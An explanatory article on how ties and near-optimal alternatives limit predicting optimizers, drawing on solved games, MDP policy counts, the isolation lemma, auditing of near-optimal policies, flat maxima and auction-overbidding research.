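# Near-Optimal Alternatives and Tie-Breaking as Limits on Predicting Optimizers

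## What it means to predict an optimizer

An optimizer is an agent or process that selects actions because they score highly on some objective. Examples include a driver looking for the quickest way home and a chess program. People often predict an optimizer by working out which action would best serve its goal and expecting it to take that action. Economists treat firms and shoppers this way, and chess players do much the same with their opponents. The method works only if one action is clearly better than the rest. If two roads home take equally long, knowing that the driver wants the quickest route isn't enough to predict which one the driver will take. The choice depends on something other than the goal, such as habit or the order in which the navigation software lists its results.

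The question of how far such ties limit prediction arises in decision theory, the philosophy of action, economics, optimization theory, computer chess and studies of trained AI agents.

### Policies, values and ties

A system can be predictable without being an optimizer. The wiki entry *Optimization* on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, contrasts the chess program Stockfish with a ball rolling down a rugged mountain. We can predict the ball's path by following the slope step by step until the ball gets stuck in a pit, but we would get wrong answers if we assumed it was steering for the bottom. Stockfish's moves make sense mainly because they later lead to a won position.

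A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every situation it may meet. One example is "Take the coast road unless it is raining." A policy's value is its expected total score under the objective, averaged over chance events. An action's value in a given situation is the expected total score from taking it and then acting as well as possible. Q(s, a) denotes the value of action a in situation s, V(π) the value of policy π, and V* the highest value that any policy reaches.

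Two actions are in an exact tie when Q(s, a) = Q(s, b). They are in a near-tie when their values differ by less than some small stated amount, such as ten seconds on a half-hour drive. The near-optimal set contains every policy whose value falls within a stated tolerance ε of the best:

Π(ε) = { π : V(π) ≥ V* − ε }

With ε = 0 only the optimal policies remain, but there may still be many of them. *3.8 Optimal Value Functions*, a page of notes on Sutton and Barto's reinforcement-learning textbook, says that in each situation one or more actions reach the maximum, and any policy that puts probability only on those actions is optimal. If each situation has only one such action, there is one optimal policy. Ties make prediction harder. Even one exact tie between two actions creates infinitely many optimal policies, because the agent can take the first action with any probability from 0 to 1 and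 still be optimal.

The tolerance matters because predictors usually know that an agent scores well, but rarely that it is perfect. If they know only that its score is within ε of the best, they cannot tell which policy in the near-optimal set it follows, and that set can be very large.

### Three targets of prediction

Suppose that a delivery driver leaves the depot each morning and that two roads to the first customer take equally long. Someone forecasting the driver could aim at any of these:

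- **The particular action.** The driver will take the north road tomorrow.
- **The probabilities of the actions.** The driver takes the north road on 70% of mornings.
- **A property of the behavior or its result.** The van will reach the customer before nine.

One morning's observation is enough to check a forecast of the road or the arrival time. Checking the 70% probability takes many mornings and assumes that the driver's habits stay the same. The targets also require different knowledge. A predictor who knows that the driver chooses by tossing a fair coin has the exact probabilities but still cannot predict tomorrow's road. Another predictor may have no idea how the driver chooses and still be nearly sure of the nine o'clock arrival, since both roads get the van there on time.

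LessWrong makes the familiar claim, about Magnus Carlsen, that a strong chess player's win is easier to predict than the player's next move. The claim compares predicting a property of the result with predicting a particular action. *Belief in Intelligence* shows that knowing a player's skill may help little in predicting a move. Its narrator, a weak player, would guess the same move for Garry Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, because in both cases the narrator would pick the move that looks best to a weak player. In both chess examples the obstacle is the predictor's own lack of skill, and a better player would predict better. Ties are a different obstacle because they would remain even for a predictor who could compute the value of every move without error.

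Forecasts of results can fail too. In his essay "True Believers", quoted in *The intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that the patterns we describe in terms of beliefs and desires impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor", absorbing physical variations that might as well be random.

### Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four

Two solved games show how much optimality can determine and how much it can leave open. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the value of a move is the score it leads to when both sides play perfectly from then on.

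In tic-tac-toe, perfect play leads to a draw from all nine opening squares, so every opening has value 0. Because of this exact tie, knowing that the first player is perfect does not rule out any opening. The second player may have far fewer optimal moves. After a corner opening, only the centre draws and the other seven replies lose. After a centre opening, any of the four corners draws.

Connect Four is the contrasting case. Two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid seven columns wide and six rows high, and the first to line up four wins. Allis (1988), in *A Knowledge-based Approach of Connect-Four*, used a program called VICTOR, which combined a search through positions with nine strategic rules, each proved correct. He found that the first player, White, can force a win by opening in the middle column, but that Black can secure at least a draw against any other opening.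 A university lecture page, *Proving Always Wins*, gives the opening values as 1 for the middle column, 0 for the columns on either side of it and −1 for the outer four. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, computed an 89.6-gigabyte table giving win, draw or loss for every position, and used it to verify that White, opening in the centre, wins in 41 plies (a ply is one move by one player).

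So optimality determines White's first move in Connect Four but not Black's reply. Allis worked through every reply to the centre opening, four of them once mirror images count as one, and all of them lose. Black's seven columns are therefore tied at exactly −1, and a perfect Black could play in any of them. If Black plays on top of White's disc, White again has only one winning move, the middle column.

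| Position | Legal moves | Moves that keep the best available result |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, empty board | 9 | 9 |
| Tic-tac-toe, after a corner opening | 8 | 1 |
| Tic-tac-toe, after a centre opening | 8 | 4 |
| Connect Four, empty board | 7 | 1 |
| Connect Four, after a centre opening | 7 | 7 |
| Connect Four, after both players open in the centre | 7 | 1 |

The players in every row are equally perfect, and only the position changes. A small change in the problem can matter as much as a change in position. In *John's Connect Four Playground*, Tromp solved the game for many board sizes and noticed that on boards six columns wide, the winning openings are never in the central columns. Someone who had learned from the standard board that perfect players start in the middle would confidently predict those games wrongly.

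Ties also depend on how finely the objective distinguishes results. Böck added a search for the move that wins fastest or loses slowest. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) uses as a reference a Connect Four solver that likewise reports the number of moves to a forced win and how long the losing side can hold out. A Black player who wants to last as long as possible may well have a reason to prefer some of the seven losing replies to others. The same refinement changes nothing in tic-tac-toe, where every drawn game lasts nine moves. A fallible opponent would break that tie. Against someone who makes the first reply at random and plays perfectly afterwards, a corner opening wins seven times in eight and a centre opening only half the time. A predictor therefore has to know exactly what the agent is optimizing, including whom it expects to play,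 before counting its ties.

Finding the ties can also take much more work than finding the value. *Misère Connect Four is Solved* (2024) describes three grades of solution, following a later scheme of Allis's. An ultra-weak solution proves who wins from the starting position, but may give no strategy. A weak solution gives one player a method for getting the best result from the starting position against any opposition. A strong solution gives perfect play from every legal position. Allis's own solution was weak, and his search stopped wherever it had found one winning move. For example, when Black answers the centre opening in the column next to the edge, he checked only one second move for White, because that move won. A forecaster of White's play would also want to know whether other moves won, but that remained open until someone computed the value of each.

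### The ceiling on accuracy

Chance puts a hard limit on guessing which action an agent will take. Suppose that the agent takes option i with probability p_i, and that the predictor must name one option without seeing the random draw. Naming option j succeeds with probability p_j. The best guess is therefore the likeliest option, and it is right with probability

max p_i

Randomizing the guess does not improve on always naming the most likely option. If the agent chooses option i with probability p_i and the predictor independently names it with probability q_i, the chance of success is the sum of the products p_i q_i. That is a weighted average of the p_i, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. For example, if the agent chooses among three options with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, always naming the first succeeds 50% of the time, while guessing with the same probabilities as the agent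 succeeds 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 38% of the time.

When k options are equally likely, the ceiling on a predictor's accuracy is 1/k, the lowest it can be with k options. If a tic-tac-toe player opens on a random square, for example, no predictor can be right more than one time in nine on average. The ceiling falls quickly over a series of independent ties. For ten choices, each between two equally likely options, even the best guess at the whole sequence is right only once in 1,024 times on average.

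The highest accuracy a forecaster can reach depends on what is being forecast as well as on the agent. Someone who forecasts only the kind of square the random tic-tac-toe player will open on can say "a corner" and be right four times in nine. Someone who forecasts a draw against a perfect opponent will always be right, provided the player's later moves are perfect. Someone who assigns a probability of one ninth to each square has the probabilities exactly right, although any single guess at the square will usually be wrong.

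The predictor needs information about the draw to raise this limit. While the draw stays hidden, more computing power or a better theory of the agent does not help. If the predictor sees a clue before predicting, the limit becomes the probability of the agent's most likely choice given that clue, averaged over the possible clues. A predictor with the agent's program and the seed of its random-number generator can reach 100% accuracy.

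### When the tie-breaking rule is known

The p_i in this calculation are the agent's actual probabilities, which can't be inferred from the objective. Nine equally valuable openings can have different probabilities. A tie-breaking rule is whatever determines which of several equal or nearly equal options the agent takes, whether or not anyone designed it. Many such rules are deterministic.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 tic-tac-toe program, for example, went down a fixed list and made the first move that applied: complete a line, block the opponent's line, create a double threat, block a double threat, take the centre, take the corner opposite the opponent's, take any empty corner, take any empty side. On an empty board, the first move that applies is the centre, so anyone with the list could predict the opening every time, while someone who knew only that the program played perfectly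 would have nine candidates. When the opponent opens in the centre, the first move that applies is to take any empty corner, so a predictor would also need to know how the program chooses among corners, perhaps by the order in which the code checks the squares.

Small implementation details can decide a whole policy. In the gambler's problem, a textbook exercise, a gambler stakes money on coin flips until he reaches a target sum or goes broke, and several stakes are often equally good. A program that tries the stakes from smallest to largest, and switches only when the next one is better by more than 10⁻⁸, produces the policy printed in the textbook. Setting that threshold to zero produces a different policy, because rounding errors can then determine which stake it picks. Reversing the order of the stakes can produce yet another. All of these policies have the same value, so the objective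 gives no reason to expect one over another, but someone who has the code can predict exactly which one it will produce.

When a program follows a fixed rule, an observer can predict its moves without reading the code. A person who has watched Newell and Simon's program open one game knows how it will open the next. But if a player chooses the opening square by rolling a fair nine-sided die, an observer who has watched a thousand games still has only a one in nine chance of predicting the next opening.

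## How many policies come close to the best

A predictor facing a tie among tic-tac-toe openings has at most nine candidates to consider. In a task with many steps, there can be billions of candidate policies, because the agent may have several good actions at each step and the combinations multiply. Counting them requires a model of the task and a way to add up the agent's losses from each departure from the best action.

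### Markov decision processes

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has four parts. The states are the situations the agent can be in, and the actions are what it can do in each one. The transitions give the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The rewards are the points the agent collects along the way. For a delivery driver, the state might be the current junction and the time, the action a choice of road, and the reward minus one point for every minute of driving.

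Some tasks end after a fixed number of steps. Others go on indefinitely, and a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, keeps their total reward finite by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter, which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

### How small losses add up

Let V*(s) be the highest expected total that the agent can still collect from state s. The loss from taking action a there is V*(s) − Q(s, a), which is zero for a best action and positive for any other. The performance difference lemma states that a policy's shortfall is the expected sum of these losses along the path that the policy itself takes:

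V* − V(π) = E[ Σ_t ( V*(s_t) − Q(s_t, a_t) ) ]

The general lemma compares any two policies, and this is the special case in which one of them is optimal. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) credits one of the first statements of it to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*.

The proof adds up the losses over all steps. Q(s_t, a_t) equals the expected reward at step t plus the expected V* of the next state, so the loss at step t is, on average, V*(s_t) minus the reward minus V*(s_{t+1}). In the sum, the V*(s_{t+1}) subtracted at each step cancels the same term added at the next step. This leaves V* at the start minus the expected total reward that π collects, which is the shortfall.

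*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves the discounted version the same way. In this version, the shortfall is a weighted average of the loss per step, with earlier steps weighted more, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). If no action loses more than δ, an agent with γ = 0.99 falls short by at most 100δ.

The lemma also weights each loss by how often the policy encounters it. If an agent loses its entire score in a situation that comes up once in 10,000 runs, its average score falls by only 0.01%. An excellent average score is therefore weak evidence of how an agent behaves in rare situations.

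### A count over twenty steps

Take a task of 20 steps without chance events, and suppose that in every state the agent can reach, at least three actions each lose no more than 0.05% of the best total. That is less demanding than it may sound. An average step contributes 5% of the total, so the three actions have to be within 1% of an average step's contribution. By the lemma, any sequence made up of such actions loses at most 20 × 0.05% = 1%. The number of such sequences is at least

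3^20 = 3,486,784,401

The number of near-optimal sequences depends heavily on the tolerance. Suppose that at each of 20 steps one action is best, two others lose 0.05%, and the rest lose more than 1%. A sequence that takes one of the two close alternatives at k steps and the best action at the others loses k × 0.05%. There are C(20, k) ways to choose those k steps and two alternatives at each, so there are C(20, k) × 2^k such sequences. For a tolerance of up to 1%, the size of the near-optimal set is the sum of these counts over every k for which k × 0.05% is within the tolerance.

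| Tolerance | Departures allowed | Sequences in the near-optimal set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05% | 1 | 41 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 801 |
| 0.25% | 5 | 583,569 |
| 0.5% | 10 | 320,420,753 |
| 1% | 20 | 3,486,784,401 |

A predictor who knows that the agent is perfect can name the whole sequence, but one who knows only that it scores at least 99% of the maximum has about 3.5 billion candidates. The near-optimal set doesn't give the probability of each sequence, so the agent may still be easy to predict. For example, it might take the best action every time. But if it picks one of the three actions at random at each step, it loses only 0.67% on average, and even the best guess at the full sequence has about a 1 in 3.5 billion chance of being right.

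Chance events increase the count further, because a policy must then specify an action for every state, not only for those on one path. If each of 1,000 states has three acceptable actions, there are about 10^477 policies, although many differ only in states the agent seldom or never visits.

The multiplication depends on the losses being small, and in some tasks they are not. In Connect Four, after both players open in the centre, White has only one winning move. Over a long run of such positions, White has only one acceptable sequence of moves against each line of play by Black.

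If the predictor knows the objective, knowing that an agent is near-optimal still rules out a great deal. If the agent in the example has ten actions at each step, 10^20 sequences are possible, and only about one in 29 billion of them reaches the 99% score. The economist Stahl (2015), in *Nearly-Optimal Dynamic Programming and Behavioral Rules*, shows that near-optimality rules out very little if the predictor may adjust the rewards to fit the behavior. His nearly optimal agent takes action a with probability proportional to exp(ν u(a)), where u(a) is the action's long-run value and ν is the agent's precision. Given any pattern of behavior, he sets u to the logarithm of the action probabilities and works backwards to rewards that would produce those values. The pattern is then nearly optimal for those rewards. So near-optimality for some unspecified objective rules out only an agent whose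 action probabilities change when it returns to the same state. Stahl's definition of "nearly" is loose, since it allows a precision of zero, at which the agent acts at random. But requiring exact optimality hardly helps, because any rule with one fixed action per state is exactly optimal for some objective, as he notes.

### Why exact ties are rare and near-ties common

The table has only one sequence in its top row, and that is typical of tasks whose rewards vary continuously. The reason is easiest to see from where a policy spends its time. Its occupancy measure gives the share of discounted time for which the agent is in state s and takes action a:

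d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s and a_t = a)

The shares sum to 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that alternates forever between two rooms has 52.6% of its occupancy in the first room and 47.4% in the second, because earlier visits count for more. A policy's average reward per step is the sum of each share times its reward r(s, a), so two policies tie exactly when these sums are equal.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) prove in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that policies that visit states differently almost never tie by accident. They attach rewards to states and use a version of the occupancy measure that records only state visits. Two policies with different visit records x and x′ tie only when the rewards r satisfy (x − x′) · r = 0. With three states, the rewards that satisfy this equation form a plane in three-dimensional space. A plane has no volume, so rewards drawn from a continuous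 distribution land on it with probability zero. The same holds for any number of states. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, and therefore finitely many pairs that could tie, so with probability 1 a single visit record is best.

The proof lets each state's reward vary freely. Symmetry removes that freedom. The four corners of an empty tic-tac-toe board have the same value because rotating the board turns one into another, so changing the value of one corner changes the others too. Ties also arise when the differences between actions are irrelevant, as when a driver can choose any of ten identical parking bays. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with 10^(10^10) actions, half of which lead from the starting state to one successor and half to another. Whichever successor is better, half of the actions tie for best. They have identical consequences, so no reward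 on states could separate them.

Near-ties need no such explanation. Suppose that n options have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability that the second-best option comes within δ of the best is

1 − (1 − δ)^n

For δ = 0.01, the probability of a near-tie is 9.6% with 10 options, 63% with 100 and over 99.99% with 1,000. The probability of an exact tie is zero in all three cases. When the agent sets a continuous quantity, such as a speed, a near-tie is hard to avoid because neighbouring speeds are usually almost equally good.

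Tasks with long sequences of choices can have a great many near-optimal options. If the losses in the twenty-step task varied continuously, all 3.5 billion sequences would have different values, but those values would still fit within a band 1% wide. The average gap between neighbouring values would be less than three trillionths of the total. In some random problems, sequences this close in value otherwise have very little in common.

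### The isolation lemma

A theorem from computer science shows how little it takes to turn a huge tie into a unique winner. Ketan Mulmuley, Umesh Vazirani and Vijay Vazirani published the isolation lemma in 1987, in work on fast parallel algorithms for pairing up the points of a network. Take n elements and any collection of sets made from them, each set being one possible solution. Give every element a random whole-number weight from 1 to N, and let a solution's weight be the sum of the weights of its elements. Then the probability that exactly one solution has the lowest weight is at least

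1 − n/N

The number of solutions doesn't appear in the formula because the argument considers one element at a time. Once every weight except that of an element x is fixed, the lightest solution with x and the lightest without it can tie only if x has one particular weight, which depends on the others. Since x has N equally likely weights, this happens with probability at most 1/N. If two solutions share the lowest weight, some element belongs to only one of them, and that element must have the weight that allows a tie. With n elements, the probability of this happening for any of them is at most n/N.

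For example, suppose a driver's journey has 20 stages with three roads at each, and all 3.5 billion routes take exactly the same time. The elements are the 60 roads. Each road then gets a random delay of a whole number of nanoseconds from 1 to 6,000, so a route's added delays total at most 0.12 milliseconds. By the lemma, one route is strictly the fastest with probability at least 1 − 60/6,000 = 99%. This holds even though there are fewer than 120,000 possible totals, so on average about 29,000 routes share each one.

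Faber and Harris (2026), in *The singleton hypergraph is extremal for the Isolation Lemma*, found the best possible bound for collections in which no solution contains another, as is the case for these routes. The probability of a unique winner is at least

n (0^(n−1) + 1^(n−1) + … + (N − 1)^(n−1)) / N^n

which for the driver is about 99.5%. They also let every solution start with a score of its own before the random weights come in. The bound therefore covers near-ties and any mixture of ties and near-ties, as well as a perfect tie.

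The route is still hard to predict. The objective now has a unique optimum, but differences of nanoseconds, far too small for anyone to care about, determine which route it is. All 3.5 billion routes are equally likely to be the best, so a predictor who knows each road's travel time only to the nearest second can do no better than guess. The rarity of exact ties therefore helps little if the predictor's estimates have any error.

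Someone who knows the weights can use them to make a program predictable. A minimum cut is the set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. If several cuts tie for the minimum, a randomized algorithm may return a different one on each run. *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms for Minimum Cut Problems* (2025) builds on the isolation lemma to perturb the weights so that the minimum cut is unique. The randomized algorithm then has only one correct answer, which it returns on nearly every run.

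### Identifying the policy by asking

Counting sequences exaggerates the difficulty if most of them are nearly the same. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, count groups of similar policies instead. They define the distance between two policies as half the sum of the absolute differences between their occupancy measures. The distance is 0 for policies that behave alike in every state they reach and 1 for policies whose occupancy measures don't overlap. Their capacity measure is the base-2 logarithm of the smallest number of balls of radius 1/H needed to cover all the near-optimal policies, where H is the effective horizon. A capacity of 10 bits therefore corresponds to 1,024 balls. They compute capacity for a stated class of candidates, such as the policies a particular training process can produce.

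Next they ask how many questions an auditor needs to find out which candidate an agent follows. Each question names a state, and the answer gives the agent's exact action probabilities there. In their main example, chance sends the agent down one of M branches, each a long corridor with two actions at every step. Every reward equals 1, so all policies are optimal. Candidate i takes the second action throughout branch i and the first action on every other branch. A question therefore identifies candidate i only if it names a state on branch i.

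More generally, let at most b candidates give an unusual answer in any one state, while the rest all answer alike. If the M candidates are equally likely, an auditor who has asked n questions names the right one with probability at most

(nb + 1)/M

The n questions can expose at most nb candidates. The agent's policy is among them with probability at most nb/M, and the auditor may then identify it. Otherwise at least M − nb candidates remain, all equally consistent with the answers, and a guess succeeds with probability at most 1/(M − nb). Combining the two cases gives the bound, (nb + 1)/M. With no questions, this is 1/M, the chance of guessing correctly among M equally likely options. In the branch example b = 1, so 90% success with 1,024 branches takes 921 questions.

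Auditors who see only single sampled actions do much worse. If the policy's only peculiarity is that it takes some action 52% of the time instead of 50% in one of 1,024 possible states, they need on the order of 2.56 million samples to detect it.

These figures describe a search for one rare peculiarity, which is a different task from forecasting ordinary behavior. Any two of the 1,024 candidates differ in only about 0.12% of their occupancy. Someone who always forecasts the first action is right about the whole run in 1,023 runs out of 1,024, without asking anything. All rewards in the example are equal, so every possible policy is optimal, and knowing that the agent is optimal rules none of them out. The assumption about the class of candidates is what reduces their number to M.

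Shihab and colleagues state that a large near-optimal set does not by itself make identification hard. Their counterexample is an agent that crosses an 8 × 8 grid from one corner to the opposite one by a shortest path. There are 3,432 such paths, more than three times the number of candidates in the branch example, but 14 questions are enough to identify the one the agent takes. The auditor asks what the agent does at the start, follows the answer to the next square and asks again. The first answer eliminates half of the paths. Watching a deterministic agent make the trip once would also identify its path.

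The work is a preprint, and its authors constructed the hard cases to satisfy the theorem's conditions. They also trained agents to navigate a maze and play a simplified version of the video game Breakout, but they inserted the hidden peculiarities themselves and calculated the required number of samples using measured action probabilities. They present those calculations as applications of the formula and do not claim that all such environments are hard to audit. How often training produces policies with such hidden differences is a separate empirical question.

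Shihab and colleagues propose changing the objective so that fewer policies come close to the best. They choose a trusted optimal policy as a reference and add a regularizer, which penalizes each policy by λ times its distance from that reference. Any policy within α of the best penalized score must then lie within α/λ of the reference. When λ is at least αH, all of these policies fit into a single ball and the capacity falls to zero. On a 6 × 6 grid with 252 shortest paths and α = 0.01, a penalty of λ = 0.02 leaves 16 paths, λ = 0.05 leaves two, and λ = 0.1 leaves only the reference path. A bonus or penalty for randomness would not have this effect, because deterministic policies with equal scores are equally non-random and would stay tied. Anyone who knows the reference also knows in advance which policy will win, which is not possible with random weights. But someone must first find an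 optimal policy worth trusting, and in large tasks they see no exact way to compute the distance, so the method would depend on reliable estimates.

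## Why large differences in behavior can cost little

Even a single decision can have a wide near-optimal set if it involves a continuous quantity such as a speed, a price or a bid. When the value has a smooth peak, the agent can move some distance from the best action before the value drops noticeably. Psychologists and economists call this a flat maximum. It makes optimization hard to test, because people can act quite differently from what the theory predicts and lose almost nothing.

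### The arithmetic of a smooth peak

Let x be the distance from the best action, and let the value be V = 1 − x². A deviation of 0.1 then costs 1% of the best value, a deviation of 0.2 costs 4%, and a deviation of 0.01 costs only 0.01%. Smooth peaks generally behave like this close to the top. The slope is zero there, so the loss depends on how sharply the curve bends. If c measures the curvature at the best action x*, a small deviation h gives

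V(x* + h) ≈ V* − ½ c h²

A tolerance of ε therefore allows deviations of up to √(2ε/c) in either direction. Because of the square root, cutting the tolerance to a hundredth of its size narrows the range of possible actions only to a tenth of its width, so better evidence about the agent's score helps a predictor less than one might expect.

The loss from a deviation depends on the curvature of V as well as on the square of the deviation. If V = 1 − 100x², a deviation of 0.1 reduces V from 1 to 0. When an agent sets two quantities, V may also be sharply peaked in one and much flatter in the other. If V = 1 − x² − y²/100, a 1% tolerance allows x to vary by at most 0.1 in either direction but y by as much as 1, so a predictor can be ten times more precise about x than about y.

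Losses can grow much faster if the best action lies at a limit. Suppose a shopper would gain from spending more but has spent her whole budget. Her value is still rising at that point, so each dollar she holds back lowers it by roughly the same amount. With V = 1 − x and x never below zero, a deviation of 0.1 loses 10% of the value instead of 1%. A peak with a sharp corner has the same effect. Where the payoff jumps, a tiny deviation can cause a large loss, as when a traveller reaches the platform one minute late and misses the train. A nearly optimal score also implies a nearly optimal action only if there is a single peak, since two equally quick roads home may be miles apart.

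In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, the psychologists von Winterfeldt and Edwards considered what flat maxima mean for experiments on perception. Researchers need some reason to believe that subjects faithfully report what they perceive. Paying for correct answers provides only a weak one if other strategies earn nearly as much as the best, because subjects then have little reason to adopt exactly the best strategy.

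For example, suppose an observer must say whether a faint signal is present, and it is present on half the trials. Her sensory reading follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 without the signal and 1 with it. She does best by answering "yes" whenever the reading exceeds 0.5, which makes her right 69.1% of the time. If she raises that threshold to 0.8, she answers "yes" on only 40% of trials instead of 50%, but she is still right 68.4% of the time.

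Subjects may therefore learn little from payoffs alone. In one experiment in *Feedback effects on cost–benefit learning in perceptual categorization*, Maddox and Bohil gave unequal rewards for two kinds of correct answer. Performance improved over successive blocks of trials when feedback was based on an optimal classifier's answers, but stayed fairly stable when it was based on the objectively correct answers. A flat maximum could explain this, but so could a wish to be accurate even if that meant less reward. Their second experiment tested both hypotheses.

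The same flatness can help someone building a decision aid. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) disputes the view that this flatness is a "curse of insensitivity". If several prediction models perform about equally well, users can choose the one cheapest to develop and easiest to understand.

### A first-price auction

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Bidding higher improves the chance of winning but reduces the profit from a win. Suppose there are N risk-neutral bidders, who care only about their expected profit, and each has a private value drawn at random between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, where no bidder gains by changing strategy alone, each bids (N − 1)/N of their value. With four bidders, that is three quarters, so a bidder with value 0.6 should bid 0.45.

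To see what a different bid costs, suppose that the three rivals follow the rule. A bid of b beats any one of them with probability b/0.75 and all three with probability (b/0.75)³. The expected profit is therefore

(0.6 − b)(b/0.75)³

| Bid | Chance of winning | Profit from a win | Expected profit | Loss against the best bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 11.1% | 0.24 | 0.0265 | 18.1% |
| 0.42 | 17.6% | 0.18 | 0.0316 | 2.4% |
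| 0.45 | 21.6% | 0.15 | 0.0324 | 0 |
| 0.48 | 26.2% | 0.12 | 0.0315 | 2.9% |
| 0.54 | 37.3% | 0.06 | 0.0224 | 30.9% |

Moving the bid by 0.03, or about 7%, reduces the expected profit by less than 3%. If values run up to $10 instead of 1, the bidder has a value of $6 and expects a profit of 32 cents from bidding $4.50. Bidding $4.80 instead reduces that profit by less than one cent.

The stakes also depend heavily on the bidder's value v, because the expected profit from the best bid is v⁴/4. A bidder whose value is $2 on the $10 scale expects to earn only 0.4 cents, and would forgo just that amount by bidding zero.

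### Harrison's criticism and the replies

In laboratory auctions, subjects tend to bid more than the risk-neutral model predicts. James Cox, Vernon Smith, James Walker and others took this as evidence against the model. In *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, Harrison (1989) objected to their comparing actual bids with predicted bids. He thought it more natural to measure how much expected payoff the subjects gave up, and concluded that by this measure the evidence was too weak to reject the simple models.

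Harrison had relied on median losses. In one of several replies that the *American Economic Review* published in 1992, Daniel Friedman pointed out that the median loss can be small even when some losses are large. He argued that, by Harrison's reasoning, misbehavior would look negligible even if four or more subjects bid at random between zero and their value. The median bidder seldom wins, so mistakes at the median cost little. In the four-bidder auction, someone with a value of $5 who bids 80% of it instead of 75% loses about half a cent in expectation. The same mistake costs someone with a value of $8, the winner's average value, about three cents.

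Friedman also objected, according to *Overbidding in first price private value* (2016), that a flat payoff could explain overbidding only if bidding too high cost less than bidding too low, and in most of the experiments the losses were almost symmetric. In the table, the higher bid of 0.48 costs slightly more than the lower bid of 0.42. Flatness explains why subjects lose little by straying from 0.45, but not why they usually bid above it. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Thomas Palfrey later compared auctions that differed in the relative costs of bidding too high and too low. They found more overbidding where it was cheaper, so the shape of the payoff has some influence. Their best account of the data combined random error with risk aversion.

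Risk aversion predicts high bids because a bidder who dislikes gambling will give up some profit for a better chance of winning. Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-price Auctions*, defended a model in which bidder j values a money profit y at y^r, where r = 1 means risk-neutral and lower values mean more averse to risk. Over most of the range of values, a bidder whose value is v should then bid

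(N − 1)v / (N − 1 + r)

With four bidders and r = 0.75, a mildly risk-averse bidder who optimizes exactly bids 80% of v, or 0.48 for a value of 0.6. A single bid of 0.48 could therefore come from this bidder or from a slightly careless risk-neutral one.

Raising the payoffs can help distinguish between the two explanations. If the experimenter multiplies all profits by 20, carelessness costs 20 times as much money, so a careless bidder has more reason to move toward 0.45. In the risk-aversion model, this multiplies the expected utility of every bid by the same factor, 20^r, so the best bid stays at 0.48. Cox and his coauthors reported that tripling the payoffs had no significant effect on bids. In later experiments, Smith and Walker multiplied payoffs by up to 20, and bids rose slightly further above the risk-neutral level, though not significantly. So weak incentives do not seem to explain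 the overbidding.

The results do not show that risk aversion accounts for overbidding either. In a 1992 comment, John Kagel and Alvin Roth pointed to auctions in which bidding one's true value is best whatever the rivals do. Risk aversion does not change the best bid in these auctions, yet subjects still overbid. Cox and colleagues replied that they had already reported this behavior and suggested that some people enjoy winning for its own sake. To test a model that included this motive, they had subjects bid against programmed rivals and either added a fixed bonus for winning or deducted a fixed fee. The bids fitted the model's predictions in 35 of 45 cases. Bidders might also make mistakes. *Identifying the Source of Misbehavior in First-Price Auctions with Bounds on Overbidding* (Rezende, 2006) distinguishes between misjudging one's own value, choosing a poor response and mispredicting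 the rivals.

Cox and colleagues also objected to measuring losses in units of utility at all. In expected-utility theory, multiplying a utility function by a positive constant doesn't change the preferences it describes, so a utility loss can't be called small in absolute terms. Money losses do have a size, but whether a cent is small to a subject depends on what else the subject cares about. Strictly, someone who cares only about money should pick the exact best bid however flat the payoff is. If flatness affects behavior, people must also care about something else, such as the effort of working out a bid. Smith and Walker built a model on that idea, in which higher stakes lead to more effort and less scatter in the bids. The model fits an earlier bargaining experiment by Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker, in which outcomes varied much less when the payoff differences were larger, although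 the theoretical prediction held up in both conditions.

Harrison was right that the distance between two bids does not measure how costly a mistake is. His critics showed that his median losses were a poor measure too, and that higher stakes did not make bidders follow the risk-neutral rule. The dispute did not settle how much of the overbidding comes from risk aversion and how much from other motives or mistakes.

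### Small losses with large effects

Cox and colleagues also found that risk-neutral bidding would have earned subjects an average of $48.42 in one series of experiments, compared with the average of $22.48 they actually earned. Each bidder's maximum can be flat despite this large gap, because a bidder who changes alone recovers much less than the group would by changing together. In the four-bidder example, if everyone bids 80% of their value instead of 75%, the winner's average profit falls by 20%, but any one bidder who returns to 75% gains only about 3%.

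George Akerlof and Janet Yellen's *A Near-Rational Model of the Business Cycle, with Wage and Price Inertia* (1985) explains how a change in the money supply can affect output and employment. In their model, some firms adjust their prices and wages optimally after the change, while others leave them alone. The firms that do nothing lose an amount that grows with the square of the change, but the effect on output and employment grows in proportion to the change.

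A firm can lose very little profit by failing to adjust its price. Suppose its sales are proportional to 1/p², where p is its price. Its best price is then twice its unit cost. If the unit cost rises by a fraction x and the firm keeps its old price, it earns exactly 1 − x² of the best possible profit. After a 5% cost increase, the best price is 5% higher, but keeping the old price loses only 0.25% of the best possible profit. When many firms hold their prices after the money supply grows, the price level rises by less than the money supply, and customers can buy more goods.

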